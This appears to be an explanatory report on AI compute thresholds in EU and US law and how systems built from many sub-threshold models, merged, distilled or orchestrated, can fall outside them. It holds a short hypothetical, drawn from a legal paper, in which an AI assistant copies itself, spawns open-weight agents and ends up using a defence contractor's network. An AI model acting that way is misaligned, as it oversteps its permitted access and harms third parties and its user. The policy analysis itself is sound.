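# AI systems built from many models that each fall below regulatory compute thresholds

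## Training-compute thresholds and the models that fall below them

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a law presumes that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be dangerous, or places extra duties on its developer. The European Union adopted one in 2024, and several American states have since passed similar laws. The people who drafted these rules had in mind a single very large model that one company trains at great expense. Developers now often connect several models, or run thousands of copies of one, to work on a shared task. When every model in such a group falls below the threshold, this raises the question of how the rules should treat the group as a whole.

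### Basic terms

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some companies publish the file for download, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep the file and sell access to the model.

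An instance is one running copy of a model. The same weights can serve any number of instances at once, given enough chips. An instance becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and lets it act over many steps. To do this, it needs supporting software called scaffolding, which keeps notes, calls the tools, feeds the results back to the model and can pass messages to other models.

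Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to produce a model's weights. Inference compute is the number used each time the finished model runs. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a total number of steps, not a speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at 312 trillion per second, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

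Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For language models there is a rule of thumb, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls the standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and the training program then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

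6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one sixteenth of the European threshold.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters to process each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, which can be far smaller than the advertised total. The formula covers only the main training run, called pre-training, and not the shorter rounds of training that follow.

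### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators need an early and inexpensive way to identify risky models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute. Their argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and many capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. More capable models are also likely to have more users who rely on them more heavily, so their failures could do more harm.

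Compute thresholds are practical partly because they can be applied before a model is trained, whereas tests of what the model can do have to wait until it exists. A company has to reserve its chips well before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will take. The EU's AI Act relies on this, and one of its recitals, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, refers to "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets.

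Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a high threshold therefore does not burden small companies, universities and individual researchers.

Heim and Koessler add that training compute is a fairly hard measure to cheat. For a given model design and training method, they say, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which carries less risk.

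Heim and Koessler call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk, because some models trained with a great deal of compute may pose little concern and some trained with little could pose a lot. They argue that the threshold should work as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, and that evaluations of each model's abilities should then determine which precautions its developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same view. Heim and Koessler accept that direct estimates of risk or capability would track danger better, but these are much harder to produce and mostly not available before training.

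If the threshold is treated as a filter, missing a dangerous model matters more than catching a harmless one. When the filter catches a harmless model, the evaluations that follow can reveal the mistake, and the regulator can relax the duties. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold gets no such review unless the regulator has another way to reach it.

### The main thresholds

| Rule | What brings a model or developer in | Status in December 2026 |
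|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP; main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, under a law similar to New York's | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
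| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Issued October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025 |

The EU threshold is the lowest of the remaining general thresholds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it successfully argues that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The starting date in the table comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

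The American state laws lean more towards disclosure. California requires developers above its compute threshold to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a payments-industry publication. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

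A model can thus be above one threshold and below another. In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, counted 33 that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. Far fewer had reached the American threshold. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The group extrapolated at the time that around 30 models would reach that threshold by the start of 2027.

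### How capable a sub-threshold model can be

Models below these thresholds range from weak to highly capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. According to Epoch AI, V3 was the best open pre-trained model available at its release. The next best, Meta's Llama 3, used more than ten times as much compute.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and sets it beside its compute estimates. A few rows from that comparison show how loose the link has become between models of different ages and makers:

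| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

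The last two models are open-weight, and their estimated training compute is below the European threshold. Both score about 20 points higher than GPT-4, which is above the threshold and was the strongest model in the world when legislators were negotiating the AI Act. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5, a gap well inside the scores' margin of error, with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. GPT-5's estimated compute is below California's threshold.

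These compute figures are rough. Epoch AI labels the two Chinese estimates "Likely", meaning correct to within a factor of ten either way, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "Speculative", meaning within a factor of thirty. Kimi K2.5 could therefore be above 10^25. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch may estimate compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly placed it above the European threshold. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is firmer because the company published it.

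The developers of some 2026 models give enough detail to apply the formula directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three per cent short of the European threshold. This figure excludes the later training, in which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then taught the final model to reproduce their skills. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that such training typically takes around 1% of the compute of the main run, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They would leave it out of the count. A recital of the AI Act would include it, and an extra 4% would be enough to put V4-Pro over the threshold.

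V4-Flash, the smaller model in the same report, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before the later rounds of training, it beat the corresponding version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of the company's tests, though not on several of those for coding and mathematics. So in well under a year, the company produced a better base model with roughly 40% less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard generally falls about threefold each year. If that pace held for three years, a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need less than 4 × 10^23, which is below even the 7-billion-parameter example above.

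The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family, is in the same range. It has 23.6 billion active parameters, so its main training run would reach 10^25 FLOP only after about 71 trillion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a strong open-weight model released in 2026, probably breaks the pattern by exceeding the European line. With 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, it would cross that line after about 16 trillion training tokens, half of what V4-Pro received. Its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's line. Interconnects' commentary *Kimi K3* ranked the model third in the world for peak performance, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

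The best closed models are still ahead of the strongest open-weight models. The gap averaged four months between January and late spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and in October Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A system built from freely downloaded models therefore uses models that are months behind the frontier.

### The problem of counting one model at a time

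Compute thresholds are considered hard to evade because a model trained with less compute should be less capable and therefore less risky. This argument concerns a single model, and does not obviously apply to someone who combines many models that each fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler define a model as its weights and source code, and count everything else, including calls to other models, as part of the "system". A threshold on training compute applies only to the model.

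Three hypothetical cases illustrate the possible consequences. In the single-firm case, one firm runs 10,000 instances of the 7-billion-parameter model on a shared task. The training compute is 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP however many copies the firm runs, because the training happened once. In the open-weight case, an individual downloads five different models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and links them with scaffolding. Their combined training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.5 times the European threshold, though no single model exceeds it. A law's counting rules determine whether the five figures should be added together. In the many-owners case, agents belonging to fifty firms trade with one another and delegate tasks, and nobody is in charge of the whole system.

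In the first two cases, a regulator who checks each model separately finds none above the European threshold, and the same can be true in the third. The threshold then gives the regulator no reason to examine what the models can do, or might do, together.

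## When several models count as one system

Applying a rule to a group of models first requires deciding which models belong to the group. A composite system consists of two or more models, or two or more running copies of one model, that use one another's outputs to pursue a task. The outputs may travel as messages, calls from one program to another, or files that one agent writes and another later reads. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a broader test, under which agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect what the others do or know. The report counts every running copy as a separate agent because each works from its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it has received so far.

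Neither definition covers a chatbot that serves a company's million customers, because nothing from one conversation reaches another, even though all of them run on the same weights. Office assistants that work for different employees but edit the same calendar or codebase are harder to classify. Nobody connected them and they share no task, but each one changes what the others find. They meet the Australian test but not the narrower definition. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate links between agents were still rare, except in coding tools that start extra agents for parts of a job.

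### From tight to loose coupling

The tightest way to combine models is to merge their weights. An engineer takes several models with the same structure, usually derived from the same model, and averages their corresponding weights. The result is a single file no larger than any of the original models. It runs without them, so nothing passes between them, and whoever holds the file controls the whole system.

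A mixture-of-experts model is one model, though its name can suggest several. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a network that uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token. Each expert is a block of weights that cannot generate a sentence on its own, and only lists of numbers pass between the blocks. The developer trains all the blocks together, along with a small component that picks which ones to use.

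In repeated sampling, a program puts the same question to one model many times and keeps the most common answer, or the one that a checking program rates highest. This is a borderline case because the program's author designs a step that selects among the answers, but the model never uses one answer to produce another.

A router sends each request to one of several models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from an early OpenAI toolkit, in which a triage agent reads a customer's message and transfers the conversation to a billing agent or a technical one. The triage agent passes control and the relevant context in one direction, under rules the operator wrote. Often only one agent is active at a time in the commercial systems that Reid and colleagues describe. Five models can therefore share a router without any two of them working on the same problem.

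An orchestrator makes several models work on the same problem by splitting a task, giving the pieces to subagents and combining what they return. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models perform this role, describes subagents that can have different tools and different underlying models. The orchestrator creates them during the run, so nobody can list the system's parts before the task begins. Terminology also varies. *SwarmBench* calls this hierarchy an "agent swarm", whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses "swarm architecture" only for agents that follow simple local rules without a coordinator.

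The loosest arrangement is a market, where agents from different firms exchange offers, orders and payments. Each firm controls only its own agent. The firms may have agreed to a platform's rules, or they may deal with each other on the open internet with no common rules. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that nobody in this position can see the whole system.

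### Two orchestrated products

Anthropic's Research feature, which dates from 2025, answers complicated questions by searching the web and a user's own files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how it works. A lead agent plans how to answer the question and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the software cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results and sends its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough material, it passes everything to a citation agent, which matches the claims to their sources before the user receives the report.

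Anthropic's instructions to the lead agent suggest using a single agent to find a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research, though early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them once they are running, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent.

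In the version Anthropic tested, Claude Opus 4 was the lead agent and the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet 4, and calls both figures speculative. If they are roughly right, both models are above the European threshold, so a European regulator would already have a reason to examine each model. Opus 4 may be above California's threshold as well.

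Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm, released in January 2026, uses much the same design with a model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The technical report says the model, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. These figures support Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. Later training would have had to increase that compute by more than 70% to reach the threshold.

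Kimi's orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent with a name and a written role, and another for sending it a task. Each subagent returns a single message when it finishes. In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per recording, and each saved its analysis to a file. The orchestrator then read the files, started nine more subagents to extract short clips, and built the page. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 78.4% and the same model working alone scored 60.6%, a difference that an examiner would miss by testing only the single agent.

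At launch the limit was 100 subagents, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* listed direct communication between them as a future addition. By April, the next model, K2.6, had raised the limit to 300 subagents, and one task could involve more than 4,000 tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says to expect a swarm task to use several times the credit of an ordinary agent task. A swarm built on the company's newer and much larger model, Kimi K3, would probably no longer be a sub-threshold system.

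### Four tests of unity

Several models might count as one system because they share a goal, one party controls them, each depends on the others, or one party owns them. These criteria mostly coincide in Anthropic's product, but looser arrangements meet some and not others.

A common goal is perhaps the most natural test, and European officials already use a version of it. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked components as a single AI system when together they serve a high-risk purpose. It is harder to decide whether to look for the goal in the individual agents or in the whole system. Moonshot AI suggests using its swarm to review a product launch, with one subagent playing a sceptical investor and another representing unusual customers. These subagents argue with each other, but together they serve one request. In a supply chain, by contrast,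 the agents can all contribute to the same bicycle while each is instructed only to get a good price.

Control is easier to check, and it matters to regulators because they can order whoever has control to act. But several parties can share control. Nugteren notes that with a coding agent such as Claude Code, different parties may be responsible for the model, the application built on it and the settings under which it runs. An operator can also lose control without changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may think it controls every agent in its customer-service system when a customer is in fact using their own agent to communicate with it.

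Removing a part and watching the rest can test for dependence. Deleting experts from a mixture-of-experts model is likely to worsen its outputs, while dropping one sample out of a thousand will almost never change the majority answer. Dependence can also run in one direction, as when Anthropic's lead agent relies on its subagents' findings but the subagents do not rely on each other's. Systems that fail every other test can still depend strongly on each other. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a single sell order set off a chain of reactions among automated trading systems and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The systems had no common goal, controller or owner, and according to Nugteren, none of them malfunctioned.

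Ownership is often the easiest fact to establish from records, but it is little evidence of what the parts do together. The million chatbot conversations, for example, have the same owner but are not connected to each other. "Ownership" is also ambiguous, since different people may own the weights, the chips and the business the agent serves.

The three hypothetical cases described earlier show how much the tests' results differ: the firm with 10,000 copies of one small model, the individual who links five downloaded models, and the fifty firms whose agents trade with no one in charge.

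| Test | Single-firm case | Open-weight case | Many-owners case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goal | Yes, the shared task | Yes, whatever the individual sets | No, except briefly when one agent delegates to another |
| Common controller | Yes, the firm | Yes, the individual | No |
| Dependence | Anywhere from almost none to strong | Weak with a router, strong if the models build on each other's work | Varies, and can be strong along a chain of delegation |
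| Common owner | Yes, the firm runs every copy | Partly: one person runs the models, but up to five developers made them | No, fifty firms |

The single-firm case easily passes three tests, but whether it passes the dependence test depends on how the firm organises the work. If each copy sorts its own pile of documents, the firm is running 10,000 small jobs side by side. If the copies write software together, they build on each other's work, including its mistakes. The owner, the controller and the training compute are the same in both cases.

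In the open-weight case, the original developers may not know that an individual has combined their models, and that individual can replace any of the models at any time. The many-owners case does not count as one system as a whole, but it contains small, temporary composite systems. For example, when one firm's agent uses another firm's agent to translate a contract, the two form a composite system until the job ends.

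Dependence and control are the most useful of the four for a regulator. If the models depend strongly on one another, testing them separately may miss something, and if a person or firm controls the system, the regulator can require them to run further tests. The many-owners case is difficult because the models can depend strongly on one another without anyone controlling the whole system.

### Whether 10,000 copies are one thing or many

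For capability, it again matters how the firm divides the work. If every copy reads a different document, 10,000 copies can get through roughly 10,000 times as much as one. If they all answer the same question and the firm takes the average or the majority view, extra copies soon add very little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A textbook formula from statistics shows how quickly this happens. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging n copies is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

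n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about 10 independent ones. A million copies would still be worth about 10.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people in a tug-of-war team each pull less hard as the team grows. It offers a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The method fits a curve with two parameters. New agents still add something if one of these, β, is above zero, but the team has a hard ceiling if β is near zero.

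Direct measurements support the same conclusion. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and calculates the average similarity across all pairs of agents. Similarity rose as agents were added and fell as they were made more varied. This method doesn't directly measure shared errors, since two agents can reach the same wrong answer in different words. Still, the result suggests that the five models in the open-weight case would provide more independent evidence than five copies of one of them.

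When something goes wrong, the copies behave much more like a single system. Reid and colleagues observe that one flaw can repeat across every instance, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. Suppose an invoice with an odd layout leads the model to approve a payment it should refuse. Some of 10,000 human clerks would probably notice, but 10,000 copies with similar instructions may well all approve it, and a copy assigned to check the others' work is likely to miss the same error. Using different models helps only to the extent that they differ, and models from separate developers can derive from the same earlier model or have learned from much the same data.

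Assigning legal responsibility requires another way of counting AI systems. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets his AI assistant, a future version of Claude, improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-weight agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The law could treat the 18 instances of Claude as one actor or as 18, and it is not obvious how it should count the other company's model and the open-weight agents.

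They argue that the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human or a firm that can answer for it. The number of copies hardly matters for this purpose, because in the single-firm case all 10,000 lead back to the same firm. The many-owners case is much harder, because people who fear liability have a reason to hide which agents are theirs. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalise the units themselves. A unit might be one copy, a cluster of copies or all 10,000.

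Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They compare holding only owners responsible to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold its own money and compute. The AI systems running it would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly organised corporations would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues predict that, over time, each surviving corporation would come to act as a single agent with consistent goals.

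This depends on AI systems responding to the threat of losing resources as companies do, which nobody has tested at scale. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. Reid and colleagues doubt that penalties can deter agents at all, because an agent's identity is so short-lived. They want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent. Even that requires records that outlast the agents, since in the story of the home network, the small open-weight agents had shut down long before the investigators arrived.

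## How current laws count compute when models are combined

European and American laws both start from the training compute of a single model to determine which AI models need extra safety duties. Neither uses dependence or control as a criterion. A combination of models can therefore reach the threshold only if the law treats the combination as one model or counts the compute of several models toward one model's total.

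### What the European count includes

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model, but does not specify how to add it up. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides the method. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

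Under the general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex then works through particular kinds:

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
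| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The second row covers merging. If someone averages the weights of five models with the same structure, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

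However, most merges combine models fine-tuned from the same base model, and the annex has no rule for this case. If the five models all began as one base model that took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning each took another 10^23 FLOP, adding the five totals counts the base model's training five times. Counting it once gives only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The second method seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because the developers trained the base model only once.

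Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here the rule is much more generous. Imagine a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that writes a trillion tokens of unpublished text for a smaller student model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing the text costs:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

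That amount counts toward the student's total, but the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not. If the student's own training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its total is 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold, even though it learned from a model at five times the threshold.

This distinction matters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose main training run fell just short of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained specialist models and taught their skills to the final model. The specialists look like parent models in distillation, so the compute used to train them would probably not count, but the compute used to teach the final model probably would. The total may also be too close to the threshold to tell whether the model crosses it, since the European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%.

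### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes over responsibility for it if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Few modifications currently reach that level.

This test and the counting rule can give different results. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with another 2 × 10^24. The annex counts the compute used to train existing weights that a developer starts from, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. But the company added only 22% of the original compute, so under the test it is not the modified model's provider, and the original developer did not make the change. The Commission could still hold the company responsible if the modification significantly changed the model's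 capabilities or risks, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

Merging models raises a similar difficulty because the guidelines can be read two ways. If only the averaging of the five model files counts as the modification, the person who merges them never becomes a provider, because averaging takes almost no computation. If the training of the four added models also counts, that person easily passes the one-third test.

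### Models that only exchange outputs

The annex has no entry for separate models that exchange messages while running. The general rule concerns compute that contributes to "the model's capabilities", and its recital covers activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". When a lead agent reads a subagent's findings, its weights stay the same, and both models are already deployed. On the natural reading, each model's compute is counted separately, so the five models that pass the threshold when merged stay below it when linked by scaffolding.

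Counting is harder when models work together during training. A developer might, for example, train an orchestrator by letting it practise with subagents whose weights stay fixed. The orchestrator learns from the subagents' outputs, so the compute spent running them probably counts toward the orchestrator's total as data generation. The compute that originally trained the subagents' model probably does not count, because it resembles the compute used to train a distillation parent or an auxiliary model.

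According to a European Commission FAQ, all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run count as one model, even if they are sold under different names. If a company fine-tunes one base model into a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that work as a team, European law may therefore treat all three as a single model. On that reading, the company would add the compute used to fine-tune all three to the compute used to train the base model. This is the closest the European rules come to counting a team's compute together, but it depends on the models' shared origin, so three models with separate pre-training runs could still count as three even if they did the same work.

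The European Commission had not replaced this method by May 2026, when its page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 version. The threshold is less settled, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made the review a priority for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. The debate is about how high to set the threshold for a single model, and a higher threshold would cover fewer composite systems.

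### Models, systems and the duties on each

The EU AI Act's category for things built from several models is the AI system, which means a model together with the other components that make it usable, such as an interface. Most agents are AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model creates a second regulated object beside the model, and that different firms may be responsible for the two. A regulator looking at five linked models would have up to five models and one system to consider.

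The duties on models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. For this threshold, the provider counts only compute that directly contributed to changing the model's parameters. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation. The duties to test for and reduce systemic risk apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP or models that the Commission designates individually.

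The duties on a system depend on its purpose. A system that screens job applicants is "high-risk", and its provider must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. When it prepared its original proposal, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

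The rules for high-risk uses do not depend on compute, so they can cover a composite system however small its models are. Officials also seem willing to consider linked parts together, as they did in the draft guidelines of May 2026. But the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A group of agents that can find and exploit software flaws would be high-risk only if it served a listed purpose, for example as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

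Some of these duties are still more than a year away. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to simplify how it takes effect. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the dates that now apply:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for systems; start of enforcement |
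| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The model rules are therefore the ones that regulators can currently enforce. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

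### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, even if it falls below the compute threshold, when the Commission judges the model to be as capable as the most advanced ones or to have a comparable impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider takes on the extra duties as soon as it learns of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

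The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data and compute, as well as its test performance, autonomy, scalability and access to tools. They also include the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

These criteria fit some composite systems fairly well. In early 2025, before issuing the guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". It later added in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation. A regulator would therefore have a legal basis for acting if it saw a modest model become dangerous as hundreds of copies working together.

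The power is still poorly suited to systems that combine models. When the Commission designates a model, the duties fall on that model's provider, even if another company wrote the scaffolding that made it dangerous. If the model is open-weight, the provider may have published the weights months earlier and cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. If the danger comes from five different models working together, the Commission would have to show that one of them meets the criteria, or make a separate case against each.

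The Commission also expects its standard to rise as AI improves, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones available at the time. A group of small models that could do what the best single model did two years earlier might be as dangerous as that model was, yet no longer count as equivalent to the frontier. Designation based on impact could avoid this problem, but the Commission has given little detail on how it would judge impact. The internal note that LexisNexis described listed further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside in 2026. The Commission calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary".

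### The American definitions

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

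California thus counts the compute used to train one model over successive rounds. It has no equivalent of the European rule on merged weights, and its statute does not mention synthetic data or distillation. A merge might be a "material modification", but averaging the weights takes almost no computation, and the statute does not specify whether the compute used to train the other models counts. Someone who only connects finished models with software has not trained anything and so does not become a frontier developer.

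The statute's definition of catastrophic risk mentions combinations only to limit what a developer must answer for. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm. The law therefore applies to a combined system only if the system includes a frontier model and that model materially contributed to the harm.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, while smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new model. The revenue test applies only to developers that already meet the compute test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue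 that runs a million agents on models below 10^26 FLOP remains outside the law.

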